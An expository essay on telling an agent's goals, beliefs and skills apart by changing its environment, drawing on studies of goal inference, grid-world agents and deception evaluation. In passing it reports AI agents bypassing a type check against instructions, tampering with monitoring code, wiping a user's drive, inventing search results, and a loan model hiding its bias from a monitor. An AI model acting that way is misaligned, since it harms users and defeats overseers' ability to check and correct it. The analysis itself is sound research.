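# Changing the environment to tell an agent's goals, beliefs and skills apart

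## Goal, belief and skill as explanations of behavior

An AI agent sometimes does something nobody asked it to do. Most of the possible causes involve its goals, beliefs or skills. The agent may have been pursuing an outcome other than the intended one, it may have been wrong about its situation or its instructions, or it may have been unable to do any better. These causes can produce exactly the same behavior, so researchers test them by changing something in the agent's surroundings, running the agent again, and checking which explanation correctly predicted what it does next.

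In a hypothetical case, a dispatcher tells a delivery robot to carry a parcel to dock A, at the top of a ramp. The robot instead carries it to dock B, on the level floor at the other end of the warehouse. The robot may want to reach dock B regardless of its instructions, it may believe that dock A is closed and treat B as the next best place, or it may be unable to climb the ramp. It would drive the same route in all three cases, so a recording of the drive would not show which explanation is right.

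An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, write it as π(a | x), the probability of taking action a on receiving input x. Training shapes the policy. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a developer lets the agent act many times and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, so that actions that earn reward become more likely. A test environment is any setting in which researchers run the agent after training, without changing its weights. A language-model agent is a text-producing model connected to tools, so its output can run commands, click buttons or send mail. Its environment consists largely of text (instructions, files and the output of its tools), and it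 often writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts.

### Definitions that an experiment can test

People may reasonably worry about applying everyday words like "wants" and "believes" to a warehouse robot. One way to address this is to define each word by behavior, and in particular by how the robot's behavior would change if its circumstances changed.

For goals, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test of what an agent intended. An agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some alternative action would make that alternative just as good for the agent. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if he were given the money anyway, but he would want it as much as before if the car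 were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he intended the payout and the car was a side effect. The same test can be applied to the robot by guaranteeing that the parcel will reach dock B whichever way the robot drives. If the robot then no longer favors driving to B, getting the parcel there was at least part of its reason for the trip.

This definition of intention only partly captures the goal explanation, because it covers means as well as ends. A coffee-fetching robot in the same paper intends to fetch the coffee, but also to acquire the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. By the same reasoning, a robot that uses dock B as a fallback because it thinks dock A is closed intends to reach B. The goal explanation therefore has to be narrower than "it intended to get to B". It holds that the agent acted as it did because it was pursuing an outcome other than the one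 intended for it. A robot pursuing such an outcome would still choose B if dock A were open and easy to reach, and the robot knew this.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper on deception by Ward and co-authors, treats beliefs similarly. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) restate the account in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed it to be false. The robot believes that dock A is closed if it drives as it would after seeing the door closed, and would go to A if it saw the door open. To explain a failure by belief is then to claim that the agent was pursuing the intended outcome but was wrong about the world or about what its user had asked for.

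The test works only if the agent would behave differently depending on whether the proposition is true. Otherwise, as Starace and colleagues also note, nobody can identify the agent's belief from its behavior. The robot that wants B and the robot that cannot climb both drive to B whether dock A is open or shut, so their behavior doesn't show whether they believe A is open.

Philosophers met this problem in animals well before anyone met it in software. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behavior shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and the other way round. The dispositional theories that Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, discuss build this into the definitions: to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. That is circular, though not hopelessly so. It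 means that an experimenter has to hold one of the two steady while changing the other. (Without experiments the position is worse, and there are proofs of how much worse.)

In a skill explanation, the agent had the intended goal and accurate beliefs but could not plan or carry out the right actions. Ignoring this possibility leads to silly explanations of the agent's goals. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on what makes behavior count as goal-seeking, gives the example of a wasp that flies into a sugar-water trap. If we look only at where the wasp ends up, "it wants to be in the trap" predicts better than "it wants sugar". By the same standard, a chess player who loses more often than not seems to be trying to lose. The essay proposes adding constraints to any goal explanation to account for how far ahead the agent can search, how much it knows and what it has wrong.

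Everitt and colleagues turn the idea into a number. They asked language models to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a few blocks, using a measuring tool with random error, and told them that they could measure as often as they liked. In a separate task each model had only to estimate the height of one block. From the errors there, the researchers simulated how well the model would do on the tower if it used its measuring ability to the full. They then computed

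GD = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

where each R is an average score: what the agent achieved, what random choices achieve, and what full use of the agent's own abilities would achieve. A GD of 1 means that the agent did everything it was capable of, even if the tower was poor. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. Often the reason was that they took too few measurements when measuring was a step in a larger job. It is tempting to read that as a lack of motivation. But combining subtasks may be a skill in its own right, and if it is, a low GD partly reflects a limit on planning.

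### Cases that strain the definitions

**Misread instructions.** *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to set up a restricted account on a computer by editing the settings for SSH, a standard tool for remote login. The agent switched on password login for the entire system because it thought this was part of the job, and it made the change as intended. Jones and colleagues class this as a failure of goal alignment, unlike a case where an agent knows the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save by mistake.

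Under the definitions above, it is a belief explanation, because the agent was trying to do what the user wanted but had a false belief about what that was. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI research site Alignment Forum, similarly classifies an action as misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it. This is partly a disagreement about labels, but it matters when comparing counts of "misaligned" behavior between papers, which may follow different conventions.

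**Agents that report one thing and do another.** In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal square. They highlight three failures in which the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked, correctly reported that the way was blocked. Judged by its moves alone, the agent would seem to believe that the way was open. Okcu and colleagues tentatively interpret some of these failures as cases where the agent has the information but does not act on it, which makes them closer to failures of skill than of belief. The evidence is limited, because there are only three examples and the model answered the questions in separate runs from those in which it chose its moves. Even so, the examples are a reason not to treat a correct answer as proof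 that an agent is acting on the fact.

**Habits.** A robot that has driven to B ten thousand times might drive there again out of habit, without pursuing any outcome. Habit is a fourth explanation of behavior, with a long history in psychology. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed if it responds both to changes in the causal link between the action and its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. Dolan and Dayan use nearly the same two criteria in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*. A habitual action persists despite such changes because the situation triggers it directly.

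Language-model agents seem to behave in similar ways. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put gpt-oss-20b in a similar grid world and removed the locked door, so that the key had no use. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In another set of grids, the agent had two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, and it picked up that key 67.3% of the time. These percentages fit any of three explanations. The agent may have acquired a taste for keys, it may have believed it would need one because the prompt explained what keys and doors were, or it may have continued a pattern from text, where keys are things that one picks up.

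An experimenter should not diagnose a habit whenever behavior fails to change. Balleine and Dezfouli warn that an actor who fails the tests may be confused or forgetful, with a goal-directed system that is working badly. Studies of people now provide good evidence of this error. In several earlier experiments, volunteers ate one food until they were sick of it, and researchers classed those who kept pressing a key to earn it as acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, ran a version with 107 students in which the rewards were money and one of them turned into a loss. Far fewer people looked habitual in this version. Habit-like responding was more common when the reward had not really lost its value for participants, and when they had misunderstood the instructions. Many of the people classed as acting from habit in the earlier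 work probably still wanted the food.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, give an older example of the same problem. Making hungry rats thirsty instead changes how they work for sugar solution, but only if they have previously drunk it while thirsty. A researcher who skipped that step would see no change and wrongly conclude that no desire was behind the rats' behavior. Experimenters can guard against such errors with a manipulation check, a separate test of whether their edit changed what it was meant to change. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues add that a group average is not enough, since the edit can work on most subjects but fail on those whose behavior looks odd.

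An agent can also hold a belief because it suits the agent's goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a case in which the language model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit a small file, but old type errors in the library blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, which violated its instructions. Its chain of thought included remarks about how much work the fixes would take and the opinion that its approach was more proper than the user's.

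If that opinion were an ordinary belief, it should show up even when the model has nothing to gain from it. But when asked in the third person what someone should do in this position, the model never recommended leaving the errors alone. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workarounds also became rarer. The belief seems to have depended on how much work it saved, so a goal of avoiding effort fits the behavior better. The second result alone would also fit a skill explanation, because fewer errors make the task easier. Investigators can test whether a belief is one of convenience by keeping the evidence fixed and varying what the agent gains by holding it.

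In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity for three reasons: she wants to help, she wants her friends to think well of her, and she likes the tax deduction. None of these reasons would be enough on its own, so Ward and colleagues count a set of outcomes as intended together, provided that no smaller set would be enough.

The robot might be like Alice, with a mild preference for B, some doubt about A and a weak motor. Fixing any one of these would send it to A, so an experimenter who stops there will attribute the behavior to whichever cause they fixed first. The problem is worse if each cause is enough by itself, because fixing them one at a time changes nothing and the experimenter wrongly rules out all three.

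### Changing the environment and leaving the agent alone

An environment intervention deliberately changes what a trained agent encounters without changing its weights. Ward and colleagues formalize this by describing the world as a set of variables, each with a rule for how it depends on the others. An intervention replaces the rules for some of these variables. For a language-model agent, rewording the prompt or editing a file counts as an intervention because the agent encounters its environment as text.

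Unlike changing the environment, retraining changes the policy. If a retrained robot drives to A, we learn that training can produce such a robot, but little about why the old one went to B. Reading a model's internals changes neither the policy nor the environment. It examines the activations, the numbers that the model computes as it runs. Okcu and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read facts off the activations. Before the model began to reason, the probes identified whether the agent held the key with 100% accuracy on unfamiliar states. Yet editing the activations gave the researchers little control over the agent's moves, while transplanting reasoning text from another decision strongly redirected them. A fact can therefore be present in a model without affecting its behavior, and an environment intervention tests whether it has an effect.

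Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their grids and swapped start and goal. These changes keep the shortest route equally long, and the researchers found no significant difference in performance. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the layout explains the effect of the useless key.

Suppose the experimenter in the warehouse has three changes available. The first is to move dock A and its sign to the level floor beside the robot's usual route to B, with the door open and in plain view. The second is to tell the robot that A is open and leave everything in place. The third is to remove the ramp and lower A to floor level where it stands, with its door out of the robot's sight. In the baseline, where nothing changes, every robot in the table goes to B.

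| Explanation | Move dock A and its sign | Tell the robot that A is open | Remove the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: it wants to reach B | Drives past A to B | B | B |
| Belief: it thinks A is closed | A | A | B |
| Skill: it cannot climb the ramp | A | B, or stalls on the ramp | A |
| Habit: it repeats a familiar drive | B | B | B |

Moving the dock changes its location, height and visibility at once. If the robot now stops at A, its goal was not simply to reach B, but either doubt or the ramp could have kept it away before. The other two changes are narrower and can distinguish doubt from the ramp. Every entry also holds only if the change worked. A robot that never received the message, or did not trust it, will keep driving to B and appear to have a strange goal, much as the students who still valued their reward appeared to be acting out of habit.

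The goal and habit rows are identical, so none of these changes can distinguish a goal from a habit. Moving dock B would distinguish them, because a robot that wants B would drive to its new location, while a robot with a habit would drive to the bare wall where B used to be. Researchers ran a similar test by moving the coin in a video game called CoinRun.

### Why the cause matters

Each cause calls for a different repair. If the robot thinks that A is closed, someone should correct the notice that misled it. If it cannot climb, it needs a better motor or more practice on ramps. If it wants to be at B, neither repair will change where it goes, and a better motor will get it to B sooner.

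Telling these explanations apart matters more as systems become more capable. *Why Did My Model Do That?* and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* both start with an agent that tampers with the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused and was, for example, trying to speed up the program, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive measures. The warning-shot post lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after testers planted defamatory articles about its developer, Anthropic, apparently because it took the articles for an attempt to smuggle in instructions. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how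 often alarming behavior is innocent.

The largest attempt to sort such cases outside the laboratory shows how hard this is without experiments. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched about 3.4 million posts on X, dated October 2025 to March 2026, for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A cheap language model cut these to 183,420 posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each from 0 to 9, with 5 or more meaning that an explanation related to scheming was more plausible than an ordinary one. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

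The classifier had only users' posts to work from, mostly screenshots of transcripts, and was instructed to default to mundane error when in doubt. That is a sensible burden of proof, but it can't establish what caused any given incident. The total also depends heavily on this rule. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter reader would have discarded about three quarters of the total. On a sample of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But Claude and the experts read the same posts, so they could all have been wrong about the cause in the same way.

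Shaffer Shane and colleagues call distinguishing scheming from malfunction perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data, and concede that limited capability might better explain several of the more severe harms. In one incident, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear the cache, and the agent wiped an entire drive, including years of photographs. It may have misunderstood the request, or understood it and pointed the command at the wrong folder. The survey describes the event as a misinterpretation, which is plausible, but a transcript alone cannot show which happened. To find out, someone would have to run the agent again on a copy of that drive, once with the folder named in the request and once without.

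## Why observation alone cannot decide

Even a much longer transcript might not have shown why the coding agent wiped the drive. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. We can describe it using a planner, a procedure that turns a goal and a set of beliefs into a policy. Different planners, given different goals and beliefs, can produce the same policy.

### One policy, several explanations

Suppose an agent controls a mechanical arm in front of two levers. Each pull releases either a coin or a token. The left lever releases a coin 80% of the time and the right lever 30% of the time. The operators want coins, but the arm pulls the right lever every time.

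Three numbers are enough to describe this agent:

- u is how much more it values a coin than a token.
- b is how much likelier it thinks a coin is from the left lever than from the right. An accurate agent has b = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
- k is +1 if the arm goes to the lever that the agent chose, and −1 if it always hits the other one.

The agent estimates that the left lever is worth u × b more than the right. The arm therefore ends up on the left lever if k × u × b is positive and on the right lever if it is negative.

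| Explanation | u | b | k | k × u × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: it prefers tokens | −1 | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Belief: it has the odds backward | +1 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Skill: its arm hits the wrong lever | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| All three at once | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

All four agents behave identically. Watching ten thousand more pulls would confirm that the product is negative, but not which factor is responsible.

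An observer who knows two of the factors can work out the sign of the third. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a similar symmetry among goals, policies and world models, where a world model is an agent's account of how its environment works. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring goals from behavior, derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The paper adds a way to derive a world model from a policy and a goal.

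Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that recovering an agent's goal and world model together from behavior alone is impossible, even in principle, without further assumptions. In one of Levine's examples, a pizza drone whose map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address drops the pizza in the same place as a drone that wants to block the highway.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

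*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. The paper is about human preferences, but its mathematics applies to any agent. The goal is a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation. Everything else, including false beliefs and poor reasoning, goes into the planner p. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

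Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. So whatever someone does on another's behalf, at least one goal consistent with the evidence would make that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

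Many of these pairs are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy, and for the lever agent they would be as follows:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs "pull right" regardless.
- The agent wants only to pull right, for its own sake, and its planner takes whichever action scores highest at that moment.
- The agent dislikes only pulling right, and its planner always takes the action that scores lowest.

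Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not help. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

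There is also a less silly rival. Take the pair that a sensible observer would choose. Reverse the reward, so that the agent wants the opposite, and reverse the planner, so that it treats every reward as its negative. The two reversals cancel and the behavior stays the same, while the program grows only slightly. A preference for short programs thus cannot separate a competent agent that wants coins from a perverse one that hates them. (This assumes a programming language in which such reversals are short. One could design a language that favors the sensible pair, but only by already knowing which pair that is.)

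Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is far more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify which departures from rationality count as biases, and how large they are. For instance, it has to account for why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

This is the weakest part of the argument. A complicated pair could still be the shortest way to produce a complicated policy, if the policy came from something like a planner and a reward. A similar trick works on physics, where one could declare that there are no laws and that the initial conditions list every event, but physicists don't usually worry about that. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because it is about as simple as the sensible pair, however complex the sensible pair is.

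People routinely attribute goals to each other and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others want and how they reason. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set would be enough to infer goals from behavior.

### Why experiments need assumptions too

Experiments do not escape this result. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in situations it has never met, and an experiment only reveals part of that policy.

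Suppose the operators swap the contents of the two levers in full view, and the arm moves to the left lever. All four agents in the table would make this move, because the swap reverses the sign of b for each of them, including those that had the odds backward. The move therefore doesn't show that the agent is pursuing tokens.

Telling the agent the true odds of the original levers is more useful. The agent with the false belief should then move to the left lever, while those that prefer tokens or have a faulty arm should stay put. The agent with all three faults would also move, but for the wrong reasons. The test works only if the message changes b and nothing else. If an agent that used to prefer tokens takes a message about coins as a request for coins, it will also move, and the experimenter will wrongly diagnose a false belief.

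These environment interventions depend on three plausible assumptions, any of which can fail: the edit does not change the agent's goal, the agent receives the information, and an agent that is trying to do a task does not do worse when the task is made easier.

The assumption that changing the environment leaves an agent's goal alone is especially hard to rely on with language models, because they may treat a statement of fact as an instruction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, discusses a test in which models answered a question about viruses. The prompt included a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. A model that knew the answer but gave a wrong one would count as deceptive.

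Google's Gemma 3 27B gave wrong letters, but it often went on to tell the user that it was trying to disrupt their plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma wanted to refuse, took the one-letter rule as an order to answer anyway, and settled on a compromise. The prompt had changed what the model thought its task was, as well as what it knew about the stakes.

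Comparing different wordings gives a partial check. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They also gave Gemini characters from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and when they then told it that it could stop roleplaying, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, whereas the MASK characters look more like roles it had agreed to play.

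An agent can read a message and not believe it. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a thriller scene that included a description of its own posture. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use, all except Gemma found most categories of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of whoever wrote the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or an engineer.

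Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious, so these answers don't prove that the models were doubtful from the start. Asking an agent what it believes is still often a good check if its answers stay the same when the question is reworded. But experimenters most need this check when the agent may be lying, and it is least reliable then.

When an agent fails at a trivial version of a task, an experimenter can conclude that it was not trying only if agents that are trying succeed at least as often on easier tasks as on harder ones. This was broadly true in the grid world of Arghal and colleagues, where gpt-oss-20b chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger and more crowded with walls.

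Removing the locked door was an exception. It made the task easier, but the success rate fell from 100% to 98.9%, and the share of optimal moves fell from 98.7% to 97.2%. The drop is small compared with the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. In the grids with two equally short routes, though, the agent succeeded 71.4% of the time with a useless key on one route and 75.5% without it. Removing an obstacle can leave a distraction behind. Gaps of this size would hardly matter if an easier version raised success from 20% to 90%, but they could mislead someone looking for an effect of a few points. The assumption would fail altogether for an agent that fails tests on purpose.

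### What an experimenter can learn about a goal

Experiments can reveal a great deal if strong enough versions of these assumptions hold. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask what an experimenter could learn by choosing the environments of an agent that has one fixed reward function, knows how every new environment works, and always acts optimally.

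Some ambiguity would remain, but most of it is harmless. An agent that assigns four states the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the same choices in every environment as one that assigns them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two sets of rewards differ only in their units, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Experiments also cannot rule out the possibility that an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, since an indifferent agent might do anything.

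Other ambiguities matter more, and the right environments remove them. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest route to square x, and passes through square y whenever one of the shortest routes does. The agent may value y, or y may just be on the way. The experimenter can add walls that make the agent choose between x and y. If it goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, it values y too, and the experimenter can estimate roughly how much from the distances.

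An experimenter with complete control over how actions lead from one state to another can recover the entire reward function:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst.
2. At every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it is indifferent at α = 0.3, that state lies 70% of the way from worst to best. The experimenter finds this point by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, for all states at once.

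The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments would be enough.

Hardly anyone can rearrange an agent's world that freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who can only build walls on a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5. They propose choosing each new maze to guarantee eliminating as many candidate reward functions as possible, whatever the agent does. They prove that this strategy gets close to the best achievable result with only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

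But these results depend on the agent being skilled and having accurate beliefs. If we applied Amin and Singh's method to the lever agent that has the odds backward, we would confidently conclude that it values tokens. Armstrong and Mindermann add that when an agent is not optimal, watching it in many more environments may not help. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language-model agents meet the necessary conditions, which include generalizing perfectly to new environments.

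### What a known goal reveals about beliefs

An experimenter can also hold the goal fixed and infer the beliefs. Suppose the operators know that the lever agent wants coins and that its arm works. They tell it that the left lever now gives a coin 100% of the time, then lower the figure step by step until the agent moves to the right lever. If it moves at 80%, it must believe that the right lever gives a coin 80% of the time, and the operators have found the agent's mistaken belief.

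Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that extends this method from one belief to a whole causal model. The agent must perform almost optimally under a large set of changes to its environment, and must be told which change applies each time. One can then reconstruct its implied model of everything relevant to its goal from the points at which it switches between actions. The model becomes exact as the agent's performance approaches the optimum.

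Usually, though, an experimenter has watched an agent in one environment and wants to know what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an agent's behavior in the first environment reveals about its behavior in the second. They assume that the agent maximizes a known measure of success and is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate in the first environment.

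Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. A patient's type determines their blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. The AI has learned exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment. Now some patients start taking a second drug that sets Z to 1. Two models of the disease, A and B here, agree completely about the original patients but disagree about the new ones:

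| Patient type | Usual Z | Treatments that work normally | Treatments that work with Z set to 1, model A | Treatments that work with Z set to 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Neither | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery with treatment 0 | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery with treatment 1 | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

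For patients on the second drug, the AI should prescribe treatment 1 under model A and treatment 0 under model B. Its past behavior cannot show which model it has learned, because both fit everything it has seen.

In the table, patients of types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1, so the drug changes nothing for them, and they give treatment 1 a lead of 0.2. The AI has never encountered the situation that the remaining 60% of patients are in. All of them might favor treatment 1, or all might favor the other treatment. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1's lead is anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since the lead could be positive or negative, an observer cannot rule out either choice.

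An experiment can therefore lead an observer to misjudge an AI's goals. An AI that has learned model B will switch to treatment 0 after the change, even though it still wants patients to recover and all its experience supports its beliefs. An observer who assumes model A would see the AI choose a treatment that cures 20% of patients over one that cures 80%, and might well conclude that it wants people to stay ill.

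The uncertainty shrinks if the edit resembles what the agent already knows. If 90% of patients had always had Z = 1, the other 10% could shift the lead by no more than 0.1 either way. Watching an agent that is also grounded in other environments narrows the range further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out nothing if the agent is told only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what.

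They also consider an AI that has learned its own notion of health instead of the intended one. If the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy by the intended measure, the lowest possible lead for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions relate, the lowest possible lead falls to −1, the minimum value, and the AI's past behavior provides no information about what it will do next.

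### When goals and beliefs are both unknown

Accusing an agent of deception means making claims about both its goals and its beliefs. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. With animals, researchers can usually guess the goal, such as food, safety or a mate, and infer the beliefs from what the animal does. With language models they are often unsure of both, so Smith and colleagues consider such attributions "very underdetermined".

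Conversation makes this harder, because a chatbot's statements are almost its only actions. If it contradicts itself, there may be no other behavior to show which statement it believes. An observer can learn more from agents that use tools, since their actions can conflict with what they say. A written chain of thought can also help. Smith and colleagues accept that the label of deception is generally unambiguous when a model spells out an intention to mislead, but they warn that future models may deceive without writing down their intentions.

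One of Smith and colleagues' harder cases is a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalize. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people without representing the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that telling the two apart would take further investigation.

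They suggest putting the model in closely related situations, trying to change its beliefs, and seeing whether its actions change too. They compare the model to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical, it has probably learned a routine and is not trying to change the owner's mind.

An experimenter could tell the loan model that the monitor now permits mentions of nationality. A model that had been concealing its reasons might then start stating them, while one acting on reflex would probably behave as before. But the experimenter would still have to check that the model believed the announcement and did not take it as a hint to bring up nationality.

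## Moving the apparent target

An announcement only works if the agent believes it. An experimenter can often avoid this problem by moving something the agent can see for itself. The apparent target is the object or outcome that an agent's past behavior suggests it is pursuing. In training, the target usually appears alongside other features. For example, if a warehouse dock always has the same sign and stands at the end of the same aisle, a robot that looks for the sign drives exactly like one that looks for the end of the aisle. The experimenter separates features that always went together in training and watches which one the agent follows.

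Amanda Woodward used this design in 1998 to study how babies interpret other people's actions. Nine-month-olds watched a woman reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they got used to it. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the woman reached either to the same place for the other toy or along a new path for the same toy. The babies looked longer when she grasped the other toy, which suggests that this surprised them more and that they had thought she wanted the toy rather than to reach that place. In experiments on AI agents, it is the researchers who, like the babies, infer a goal from the actions they watch.

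### A maze with two kinds of floor

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) uses a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of either the left or the right arm. The floor is sand when the pill is on the left and grass when it is on the right. An agent that always finds the pill may be looking for the pill itself or using the floor to decide which way to turn.

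They tested agent A, which had trained only on the two mazes just described, and agent B, which had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill. In one set of runs, they picked one of the two usual mazes at random and then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm. In another set, they chose the floor at random instead. The table gives the probabilities they estimated from 1,000 runs.

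| What the agent does | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left (observation) | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill is on the right (observation) | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the experimenter puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the experimenter puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the experimenter lays the "left" floor | 0.996 | 0.515 |
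| Goes right when the experimenter lays the "right" floor | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(In the original table, grass goes with left and sand with right, the reverse of the training mazes. This is probably a slip in the labels.)

Under observation, the two agents are nearly identical. Once the experimenters place the pill themselves, agent A finds it about half the time and agent B still finds it almost always. Two formulas show where the difference comes from. Here f stands for the type of floor, and do(pill left) means that the experimenter put the pill on the left:

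P(left | pill left) = Σ_f P(left | f, pill left) × P(f | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | f, pill left) × P(f)

The second line is called the adjustment formula. Both lines average the agent's behavior over the two floors, and only the weights differ. Suppose an agent looks only at the floor, and always goes left on sand and right on grass. In the unedited mazes, a pill on the left always comes with sand, so sand gets all the weight and the probability of going left is 1. When the experimenter places the pill, the floor keeps its usual frequencies, so sand and grass get half the weight each and the probability is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

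To use the formula, we need to know what the agent does on grass when the pill is on the left. That combination never occurs in the unedited mazes, so we can't find this out by watching the agent in them and have to build a maze where it does occur.

Agent A's two figures for the moved pill are also consistent with the agent having no interest in it. If the pill attracted the agent even slightly, we would expect both figures to exceed one half. Instead, one is above and the other below, and they add up to almost exactly 1. We would expect this if the pill made no difference and sand were a little more common than grass in the sample.

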